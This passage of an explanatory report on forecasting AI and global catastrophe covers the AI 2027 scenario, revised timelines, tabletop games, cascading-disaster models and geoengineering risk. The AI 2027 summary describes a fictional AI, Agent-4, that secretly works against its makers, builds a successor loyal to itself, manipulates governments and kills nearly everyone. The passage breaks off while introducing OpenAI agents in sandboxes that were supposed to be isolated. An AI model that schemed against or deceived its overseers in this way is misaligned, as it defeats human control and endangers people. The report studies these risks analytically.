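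Companies can also commit themselves to a sign in advance. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But METR's confidence interval includes values both below and above it, so people can still disagree about whether even a numerical sign has appeared.

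### The chain in AI 2027

The best-known dated story about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three co-authors wrote the content one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the content in a livelier style. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

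The story depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a *progress multiplier*. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

The table gives the main steps. The signs in the last column are suggestions and do not come from the scenario.

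| Date in the story | Event | Why the actor does it | Sign that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research | To beat American and Chinese rivals | Independent audits of research speed |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its companies' AI research | It has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Leading researchers move to one state-backed project |
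| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 | Its own models are falling behind | The United States publicly accuses China |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over programming at OpenBrain | Programming limits the pace of research | The company stops hiring programmers |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 | Its competitors are falling behind and want regulation to slow it down | Outside testers publish their results |
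| September 2027 | Agent-4 secretly works against the company | Its training rewarded answers that merely looked honest | Safety staff report the warning signs |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a warning, and an oversight committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | Members fear the AI, but also fear losing a two-month lead over China | Congress demands testimony |

### Two endings from one vote

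In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins trust through useful advice and ordinary lobbying, and by mid-2028 officials accept almost everything it recommends. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build new weapons, then arrange a peace deal. Under the deal, both countries install a jointly designed AI that secretly serves the AIs' interests. In 2030 this AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

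In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is instead 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president transfers computing power from the trailing companies to OpenBrain. Safer-1's more capable successors obey their owners, the two countries make peace, and a world government forms under American control.

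This ending avoids extinction, but it may still count as permanent disempowerment. A small committee of executives and officials controls the AI systems, while most people live comfortably but have little influence. An analyst who cares only whether *some* humans remain in charge would call it a success. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either path. The happier path also depends on luck, since researchers go from a model with the wrong goals to one with the right goals in about two months.

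The endings differ by two votes out of ten, which shows well how much could depend on a few people. But the story is the same in both until October 2027, and both reach superintelligence, one in December 2027 and the other in April 2028. Neither branch reflects the view of readers who doubt that AI could speed up research 50-fold. A third ending, in which the speedup stays at 4-fold because experiments take too long, would have tested the assumption that critics dispute most.

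### The forecasts behind the story

Separate forecasts support the scenario's dates, one for when an AI will do all the programming at an AI company and another for the "takeoff" that follows. For each stage, Kokotajlo and colleagues first estimate how long people would need without AI's help, then adjust for the speedup.

The step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the intellectual work of AI research, shows how this works. A commenter on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, restates the argument with a figure of perhaps five years for people working alone. The story allows five months, from March to August 2027, so the multiplier has to average about 12. Joining the story's own values for March, June and August with straight lines gives

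3 months × 7 + 2 months × 17.5 = 56 months

of ordinary progress, or nearly five years. The dates and multipliers therefore fit together. If the multiplier stayed at 4, the same step would take 15 months.

The story is also faster than its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. This is normal for a forecast with a long tail. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next three years 10 percent, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, has a median at the end of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

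### How the dates have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

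| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index |

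Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a date. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the wait becomes 49 months and ends in May 2029. At 75 percent, it becomes 43 months and ends in November 2028. The calculation assumes a constant pace, although the scenario is about a changing one.

The 65 percent figure also depends on how the graders averaged the predictions. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, grouped them into categories before averaging, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75 percent, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Grouping is reasonable because it avoids counting computing power seven times, but the choice of method moves the expected date by months.

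The story's qualitative predictions were more accurate. As it described, coding agents became useful while general-purpose personal assistants struggled to find users. Some of the other correct predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. Their worst error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI, though they think they may have picked a poor survey to measure it.

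The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* also scores the predictions, giving each a status from a set of six that runs from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". It lists evidence for and against each prediction and notes what would change the status. That note makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later.

### Revised timelines

The story has not changed, but its writers have revised their forecasts several times. The table tracks Lifland's median date for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

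| When he gave it | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About 2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) attributes the April change to the measured speed of coding progress and the sudden popularity of coding agents. A much larger revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

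Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. They calculate that this puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.45 times the old rate. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) emphasizes that METR presented the 80 percent as a guess and thought that other causes had probably contributed when the speedup began.

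Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' own computer model had given a speedup of 1.7 by November less than a 4 percent chance. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date deserves little weight because the filter leaves only the model's oddest futures. Simpler projections of current trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors acknowledge that the model was wrong and are still looking for the reason.

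### Criticism of the models

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a detailed critique of the original timeline forecast. The forecast relied on AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together, including the first, fit into a finite period:

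D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. This is a finite-time singularity, like the one in the population equation. The date depends mostly on the shape of the curve and little on evidence about current AI.

The authors reply that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must bend upward eventually. That is a fair reason to expect a bend but does not justify 10 percent or any other particular rate. In July 2025 they published corrections that made the median forecast about a year and a half later. They also found that they had drawn one curve on a published graph incorrectly. Measured progress on coding tasks was 66 percent as fast as that curve but 104 percent as fast as the correct one.

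By August 2026 they called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" and preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, and 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching that point in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the growth would take 15 months. This method is easier to understand than the old one, but it relies on employees' guesses about their own productivity.

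The grading is also disputed, as in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts about a score of just 17 percent for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario had the speedup rising from a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and the real figure is now 1.25. Measured from 1.2, progress is 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17 percent. If the real starting point was 1.05, the actual rise was 0.2, or 67 percent of the predicted one. The real figure is below the predicted 1.5 in both cases, but in the second it started lower and rose faster.

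The newest objection concerns the last part of the chain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with his position. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, which people who expect slower progress usually dispute. Other fields may need data that a company cannot generate on its own computers. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for *experiments* explains some of the speedup, since METR's clearest finding concerned the computing power used for training.

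The objection is strong because it identifies a link on which the new evidence has almost no bearing. Lifland conceded part of it in August, when he wrote that his team's model assumes data improve in step with algorithms, and that modeling data separately would probably lengthen the timeline somewhat. The team's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore much better supported than its forecast for AI that can do every office job.

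### Letting other people make the decisions

In a *tabletop exercise*, participants rather than a story's writers decide what each character does. They take roles such as president or head of an AI company, receive the information that person would have, and announce their moves. A facilitator then works out what happens next. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises, which they say forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI. Hundreds of people took part, according to their notes on the project.

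Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described in 2020, is one of the best-documented AI games. Teams represent governments and technology companies, and choose which technologies to develop, how much to invest in safety, and whether to cooperate with, spy on or obstruct one another. The players have included officials, company staff and researchers.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Alexander Saeri describe what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilize the game, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team gains little from a lead that a rival can steal.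 These are facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for proving them.

A game is a good way to show what a decision depends on. To examine the vote in *AI 2027*, an analyst could give the leaked warning to several groups of ten people and ask each group to vote, telling half the groups that China is two months behind and the other half that it is a year behind. If the larger lead made many more groups vote to slow down, the analyst would learn that the size of the lead matters more than the quality of the safety evidence. The players' explanations may be even more useful, since they could reveal an option the writers missed, such as asking a foreign laboratory to check the AI.

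However, the frequency of an outcome in a game is not its probability in the world. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 43 games ended in war. The sampling error alone would be about 15 percentage points in either direction, and that margin covers only the variation expected if similar people played the same game again. The rules also determine some of the results. If a designer gives every attempted theft a 50 percent chance of success, about half the thefts will succeed. The players risk nothing, they know that the subject is AI catastrophe, and few of them have held the jobs they are playing. Playing more games does not remove these errors, because the same facilitators and rules affect every game.

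### When people act on the story

A published scenario can change the events it describes. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what its authors consider the least bad plan they know of. The authors have gained an audience, but this does not show that any official made a different decision because of the scenario.

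The scenario has had a clearer effect on how specialists talk about the evidence. When METR's report appeared, Mowshowitz described the results as several months ahead of the "AI 2027" timeline, and readers knew what he meant. A shared story with dates makes such comparisons easy, but it may draw attention away from chains that nobody has dated, such as gradual disempowerment. Agreement among people who have read the same story is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their timelines in November, though many skeptics remained.

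Some of the possible effects are harmful. In the story, American leaders refuse to stop because China is close behind. An official who takes this as a forecast might conclude that a race is unavoidable and help start one. The story could also affect AI systems, because companies train them on text from the internet. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that science fiction themes seem to influence AI behavior, and a widely copied story about an AI that deceives its makers would add to that material. Nobody has shown that this story has had such an effect. A writer can reduce the first danger by describing the cooperative branch in as much detail as the race, and both dangers by leaving out instructions that a person or machine could follow.

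A warning that works can also make its author look wrong. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. This protects them from blame if governments slow AI down in response to the warning, but it also gives them an excuse if progress stalls for technical reasons during a mild slowdown. To prevent that, they would have to say in advance how large a slowdown must be before their forecast for 2027 no longer applies.

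## Modelling repeated shocks and recovery

Catastrophe scenarios with dated events usually end soon after the worst has happened, so they don't show whether the world would recover. To model recovery, an analyst has to follow output, population or some other measure for decades after the shock, and decide what happens if another shock arrives before the recovery is complete. Undheim and Ahmad (2024) tried this at Stanford University in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*. They turned five disaster scenarios into growth curves from 2025 to 2075, then combined the scenarios to find out how many major disasters would put humanity on a path toward extinction.

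### The Stanford model

The model follows 19 indicators in six dimensions, each with a published data series behind it:

| Dimension | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Transistors per chip, connected devices, cost of reading a genome, submarine cables, energy consumption |
| Governance | Geopolitical risk index, armed conflicts involving states, World Bank governance scores, military spending |
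| Economy | Patent applications, trade as a share of output, growth of world output, industrial robots |
| Social dynamics | Population growth, migrants as a share of population, Human Development Index |
| Ecology | Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, Living Planet Index of wildlife |
| Health | Share of adults who are obese |

Undheim and Ahmad had hoped to use 64 indicators but dropped most of them because the data were poor or overlapped. Obesity is the only indicator of health, and it would fall in a famine. Some of the long-range projections rest on only ten years of data. The number of transistors per chip grew by 41 percent a year between 1971 and 2019, and fifty more years at that rate would multiply it by about 29 million. Undheim and Ahmad admit that some of their growth rates look unrealistic but adjusted them only slightly.

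Each disaster changes the yearly growth rates of the indicators. A "high" change alters a rate by 50 percent, a "medium" one by 30 percent and a "low" one by 0 to 10 percent. World output grew by 3.5 percent a year in Undheim and Ahmad's data, so a high negative change lowers its growth to 1.75 percent. An economy at 100 in 2025 that grew by 3.5 percent a year for 25 years and by 1.75 percent a year for the next 25 would reach 365 in 2075, instead of 558 without the disaster. Its output would be about a third lower, although it would have grown every year.

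| Narrative | Main events | Change in growth rates | World output by 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and collapse | Fusion power brings a long boom, which ends in disaster in 2050 | Up 50% in 2030–50, down 50% in 2050–75 | Has probably recovered |
| Climate cataclysm | Warming passes 2°C from 2040, and a drought destroys half of food production in 2055 | Down 30% in 2040–75, and down 50% in 2055 | Has recovered from a drastic fall |
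| Runaway AI | Elites ally themselves with AI, and attempts to block it fail | Up 50% in 2050–75, but down 50% for social indicators | Rises steeply |
| Synthetic biology in the wild | Two laboratory leaks contaminate ecosystems | Down 50% in 2040–75, except for technology and the economy | At or above its normal path |
| World War III | A war in 2055 leads to nuclear winter | Down 50% in 2055–75 | Barely back to its 2025 level |

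Undheim and Ahmad's assumptions largely guarantee their conclusion that the world would recover from even a very severe single disaster within 25 years, as it has in the past. In most of their narratives, a negative shock slows growth without reversing it. They also assume, based on the Great Depression, that the effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. They moved the disaster in the growth-and-collapse story from its original date of 2071 to 2050 so that the curves would have time to show a recovery.

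The war is an exception, and its figures are inconsistent. Output falls to 80 percent below its 2025 level by 2070, but halving a positive growth rate cannot make output fall. Output then returns to roughly its 2025 level by 2075. Rising from 20 to 100 percent of that level in five years requires growth of 38 percent a year, while in the story governments are collapsing across the industrialized world.

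### Combining the disasters

Undheim and Ahmad then combined the narratives. When runaway AI is combined with synthetic biology, AI speeds up the spread of contamination from a laboratory leak until only an elite has enough drinking water. When it is combined with the climate cataclysm, drought halves food production, elites give AI systems access to secure networks, and most major governments collapse. The third scenario, "globalization collapse", combines the long boom with the drought and a governance crisis, and includes mass migration and a series of reactor disasters in 2071. The "monster scenario" contains every disaster from all five narratives, and only scattered indigenous communities survive it relatively unharmed.

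They modeled these mixtures in three steps:

1. Combine the indicators into one index for each dimension, on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the important ones. World output has the most weight in the economic index.
2. Make the growth rate of every index negative, and allow very little rebound before 2075.
3. In the monster scenario, multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3, because disasters that overlap make one another worse.

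Most of the mixtures show no path to recovery by 2075, but this is closer to an assumption than a finding because step 2 rules out most of the rebound in advance.

Undheim and Ahmad give three different answers to their main question of how many disasters it takes:

| Part of the paper | Assumption | Disasters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Two disasters together do twice the damage | Five to seven |
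| Abstract | A "modest interaction effect" | Three to five |
| Conclusion | None stated | Two or more |

The first two answers are compatible. Two disasters that don't interact do twice the damage of one, and it takes many of them to ruin the world. If each also doubles the effect of the other, the pair does four times the damage, and fewer are enough. But the conclusion gives the lowest number and not the strength of interaction it requires. The paper also shows results only for pairs of narratives, one of those pairs with a governance crisis added, and for all five narratives together. A threshold of seven must therefore count individual events within the narratives, such as the two laboratory leaks. Anyone who quotes one of these thresholds should include its assumption.

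### What decides whether an economy recovers

A much simpler model shows how strongly the result depends on the assumed rebound. Take an economy at 100 in 2025 that grows by 3 percent a year and reaches 209 in 2050. A disaster then makes it shrink by 5 percent a year for seven years, to 146 in 2057. Its size in 2075 depends on what happens next:

| After 2057 | Output in 2075 |
|---|---|
| Growth returns to 3% a year | 249 |
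| Growth stays at zero | 146 |
| The 5% decline continues | 58 |

The three economies suffer the same shock and are identical until 2057, so the fourfold difference between the best and worst results comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about the following 18 years. The multiplier matters much less. If it applies to the yearly decline, a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 raises that decline from 5 percent to between 5.5 and 6.5 percent and lowers the worst result from 58 to between 51 and 39.

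The analyst also has to decide whether recovery means regaining the old peak or returning to the path the economy would have followed without the disaster. In the best case, the economy passes its old peak of 209 in 2069. By 2075 it reaches 249, which is still 43 percent below the 438 it would have reached without the disaster. That gap will remain unless the economy grows faster than 3 percent a year for a while, as economies often do after a war or a slump, when idle factories reopen.

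The model's end date can also change the conclusion. If the same seven-year shock begins in 2068, output in 2075 is again 249, but in this case it has just fallen from 356. A model that stops in 2075 would show no recovery.

Now suppose the shock repeats, with seven years of decline each time and 3 percent growth in all other years. The table gives output in 2075 for shocks that do not affect one another and for shocks that hit a weakened economy harder:

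| Number of shocks | Decline always 5% a year | Each decline 1.3 times as steep as the last | Each decline twice as steep as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| 1 | 249 | 249 | 249 |
| 2 | 141 | 126 | 97 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 | 17 |

If ruin means ending up poorer than in 2025, it takes three shocks to cause it when they interact weakly or not at all, and two when they interact strongly. These numbers would be higher if the shocks were milder or ruin were defined more strictly. Because the number of disasters needed to ruin the world varies, evidence about how much one shock makes people more vulnerable to the next is more useful than a count of shocks.

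### Economic decline is not extinction

Undheim and Ahmad write of a path toward "humanity's extinction based on economic decline alone," but they acknowledge that even the monster scenario stops short of extinction. Their model does not include deaths, and they recommend that later studies model mortality.

An economy can shrink a great deal without bringing humanity close to extinction. At 3 percent growth, an economy takes about 18 years to go from 58 to 100, so the worst case in the simple model leaves a world economy roughly the size it was in 2007. More people would share that output in 2075, and many of them would be very poor, but humanity was not close to dying out in 2007. A steady decline of 5 percent a year halves output every 13 or 14 years and never reaches zero.

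Output and survival can even move in opposite directions. American output fell by nearly 30 percent in the Great Depression, but José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found that life expectancy in the United States rose between 1930 and 1933. Undheim and Ahmad cite this study as a source for the model's assumptions. The synthetic biology narrative ends in extinction, but its modelled output keeps rising because a profitable new industry makes up for the losses and the model leaves out long-term ecological damage. Output also rises steeply in the runaway AI narrative while people lose control of their institutions, so these two futures would look the best to someone who saw only the output curves.

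Undheim and Ahmad believe the real effects would be far worse than the modeled ones, because the model leaves out most of the ways disasters interact. They may be right, but the model also leaves out most of what governments would do in response, and nobody can tell from the model which omission matters more.

Undheim (2023), in *Scenarios 2075*, reports a related survey in which 145 experts did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction but were strongly concerned about 2225 and later. Technology worried them most, especially the combination of AI and biotechnology. The survey included short versions of the five disaster stories, so unfamiliarity with how things might go wrong does not alone explain the respondents' lack of concern about 2075.

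"Expert" is a loose term here. The *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative page that recruited respondents, invited scientists, futurists, activists, students and executives, along with anyone the risks were likely to affect. An open call tends to attract people who are already worried. The answers also date from 2023 or earlier. In the runaway AI narrative, general intelligence does not arrive until about 2050, much later than *AI 2027* forecasts. The same respondents might answer differently today.

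### A disaster that causes a second one

A multiplier of 1.3 represents the added harm of overlapping disasters but not its cause. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) describe the mechanism for one pair of disasters. Their chain starts with geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), using the same reflective particles as in Arnscheidt and colleagues' example of latent risk.

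The technique is tempting because it might cost only several billion dollars a year and take about ten years to develop and deploy. But the particles fall back to the surface within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stops while greenhouse gas levels are high, the temperature climbs to where it would have been without the program. In computer simulations, it rises by around 2°C per decade, about ten times the rate of warming when Baum and colleagues wrote.

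Because stopping would be so harmful, people would have a strong reason to continue. The most likely cause of a sudden end to the program is therefore a separate disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, that destroys the ability to run it. How big that disaster must be depends on how many countries can run the program. A single country might lose the ability through a local war or an economic collapse, but other countries could then take over and phase the program out slowly. If many countries can each keep it going, the disaster has to be enormous. Baum and colleagues judge that the Second World War would not have been big enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 influenza together, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technology. A widely shared program is thus much harder to stop, but if it did stop, nearly every country would already be in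 ruins.

The survivors would then face rapid warming on top of the first disaster. Many would live in isolated farming regions, with dwindling supplies of fuel and fertilizer. These communities might manage in a stable climate, since people have farmed by hand for most of history, but in a rapidly warming one, a few days of extreme heat at the wrong moment could destroy a harvest. Farmers might not know what to plant from one year to the next, because the scientists who could have told them would be gone, and they might not have the right seeds anyway. If the first disaster were a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could also cool the planet sharply before the warming began.

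Baum and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out extinction. Survivors might adapt and even build a stronger civilization, or food supplies might fail everywhere and humanity die out. In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum calls the human response an open research question, and it remains one. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) describes a continuing debate over how serious and how manageable such a shock would be, with global societal collapse at one extreme. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, ask whether the risks of large-scale solar geoengineering could exceed those of climate change itself. One reason for optimism is that the particles fall slowly, so a pause of a few months should do little harm if people can then resume geoengineering.

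The chain changes the way to judge geoengineering. Baum and colleagues compare the chance of permanently destroying advanced civilization with the program and without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worldwide collapse has a 10 percent chance of happening whether or not the program exists. Without the program, the chance of permanent destruction is 2 percent if the collapse happens and 0.2 percent, from climate change alone, if it does not. With the program, it is 5 percent after a collapse and close to zero otherwise. The totals are

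without geoengineering: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%

with geoengineering: 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%

The program increases the total risk, even though it solves the climate problem in nine cases out of ten. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent, the total risk would be 0.29 percent without the program and 0.25 percent with it, so the program would be worth having. The better choice depends on the probability of wars and pandemics unrelated to the climate, which someone studying only geoengineering would have no reason to estimate.

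The calculation assumes that geoengineering does not affect the chance of collapse. Geoengineering might raise that chance, since a country that benefits from warmth could go to war over the program, or lower it, since a world with less climate damage might be more stable.

### Three places to cut the chain

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a general way to organize the safeguards. They divide every route to extinction into an origin, a spread to global scale and a final stage that reaches everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

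p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Each is conditional on the one before. A separate layer of defense works on each factor:

| Layer | What it does | Factor it lowers | Example from the double catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeps a catastrophe from starting | c | Cutting emissions, so that the world needs less geoengineering |
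| Response | Keeps a catastrophe from becoming global | g | Giving several regions the ability to continue the program |
| Resilience | Keeps some people alive and able to rebuild | e | Supporting self-sufficient communities that can farm in a changing climate |

If c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, then p is 0.1 percent, and halving any one of c, g or e halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how easily each factor could be halved, instead of how many percentage points could be taken off it. Lowering g by five points, from 20 to 15 percent, removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering c by five points, from 10 to 5 percent, removes half.

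Prevention depends on who creates the danger and what they know. Fail-safe designs help against accidents but do little against someone who intends harm. When millions of people each contribute a little to the danger, as with greenhouse gases, they usually need an agreement to prevent it.

*Response* is nearly useless against a large asteroid, which does global damage at once, so money for that risk should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. Response is most valuable when damage grows in many moderate steps, as in an epidemic, because each step is a chance to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the disaster must not disable the plan for responding to it. For example, a power company should not keep its blackout instructions only on a computer.

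Resilience is why most global disasters would not cause extinction. To cause extinction, a disease or war would have to kill even submarine crews, isolated peoples and everyone in shelters, or leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves. Some places are safer than others, but none is safe from every hazard. *No Place to Hide?* compares regions' resilience to nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other hazards, and finds that Australia does well against the widest range of them. Australia would also need continued trade and international cooperation.

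With a large enough budget, it usually makes sense to fund all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. Some measures strengthen all three. If better international cooperation halved c, g and e, for example, the risk would fall to an eighth of its original level.

The formula covers one risk at a time and omits how the layers affect one another. Travel restrictions that slow an epidemic can slow research on a cure. A disaster can also weaken the defenses against the next one. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at one airport forced planes to divert to another. The second airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff, and two collided there.

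Recovery time therefore affects the probability of extinction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a global catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction directly and leaves any survivors weak for ten years. Another global catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening in those ten years, and a 20 percent chance of killing the survivors if it does. This adds 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1 percentage point, which doubles the risk. Halving the recovery time would remove about half of the added risk. In the double catastrophe, however, the first disaster makes the second almost certain, and the total rises to about 21 percent with the same figures.

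### Showing that damage is permanent

A curve that is still falling in 2075 shows only that the model stopped in 2075. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. For permanent damage in general, an analyst can turn this requirement into five tasks:

1. Name what people have lost and the level that would count as getting it back. A return to the old growth path is a much higher standard than a society that can feed itself and pass on its knowledge.
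2. Explain why nobody stopped the damage while it was spreading.
3. Account for the places that suffered least, since recovery would probably start there.
4. Identify the obstacle to recovery, and compare how long it lasts with how long the survivors can hold out.
5. Explain why the survivors could not work around the obstacle, for example by moving or by growing different food.

The double catastrophe does well on the second task, because the collapse itself destroys the means of continuing the program. The fourth task is harder, because rapid warming ends once the temperature has caught up. If the particles had been masking 4°C of warming, a rise of 2°C per decade would last about 20 years. The climate would then be hot but change more slowly. For the loss to be permanent, the survivors would have to die out within about that time, or some other obstacle would have to prevent recovery afterwards.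 Baum and colleagues name food as the most likely cause of failure, but they do not estimate how many regions could still grow enough.

Past recoveries from war are weak evidence that the world as a whole would recover from a global collapse, and no evidence that it would not. Undheim and Ahmad cite research showing that after wars between 1970 and 2008, foreign investment took 4.5 years on average to recover, and 19 years at most. The countries affected could all trade with, borrow from and buy machines from a world that was still intact. After a global collapse there would be no such outside help. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage fully justify efforts at prevention, but that it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

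Permanent disempowerment needs a different check, because there may be no fall in output to recover from. The analyst has to show that people have no effective right to decide, no workable replacement for the systems they depend on, and no institution able to revise the arrangement. If people still have any of these, the loss may be severe without being permanent. Of the 19 Stanford indicators, only the World Bank's governance scores come close to measuring these conditions, and they measure how well governments work today, not whether people could take back a decision they had handed to a machine.

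## Checking an analysis against evidence and known errors

An analyst can't test a whole chain that ends in global catastrophe, but can take one link at a time and look for cases where it held or failed. Earlier links are easier to check because versions of some of them have already happened. The claim that people could never recover is usually the last link and the one with the least evidence.

### Testing a single link

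A link can be tested only if the analyst states when it applies. Almost no evidence could disprove "AI systems might gang up on us", so a more testable version would be "AI agents that a company runs in separate, closed environments will find ways to work together without instructions to do so". Before looking at the evidence, the analyst should write down what would count for and against the link. The analyst should also search for cases where the link could have operated but did not.

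Analysts should adjust an estimate according to how much more likely the evidence is if the link holds than if it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives a link a 30 percent chance of holding, or odds of 3 to 7. An observation that is ten times as likely if the link holds raises the odds to 30 to 7, or 81 percent. Even a frightening observation should not change the estimate if it is equally likely either way.

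### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. To pass a task, the agent had to exploit a stated weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

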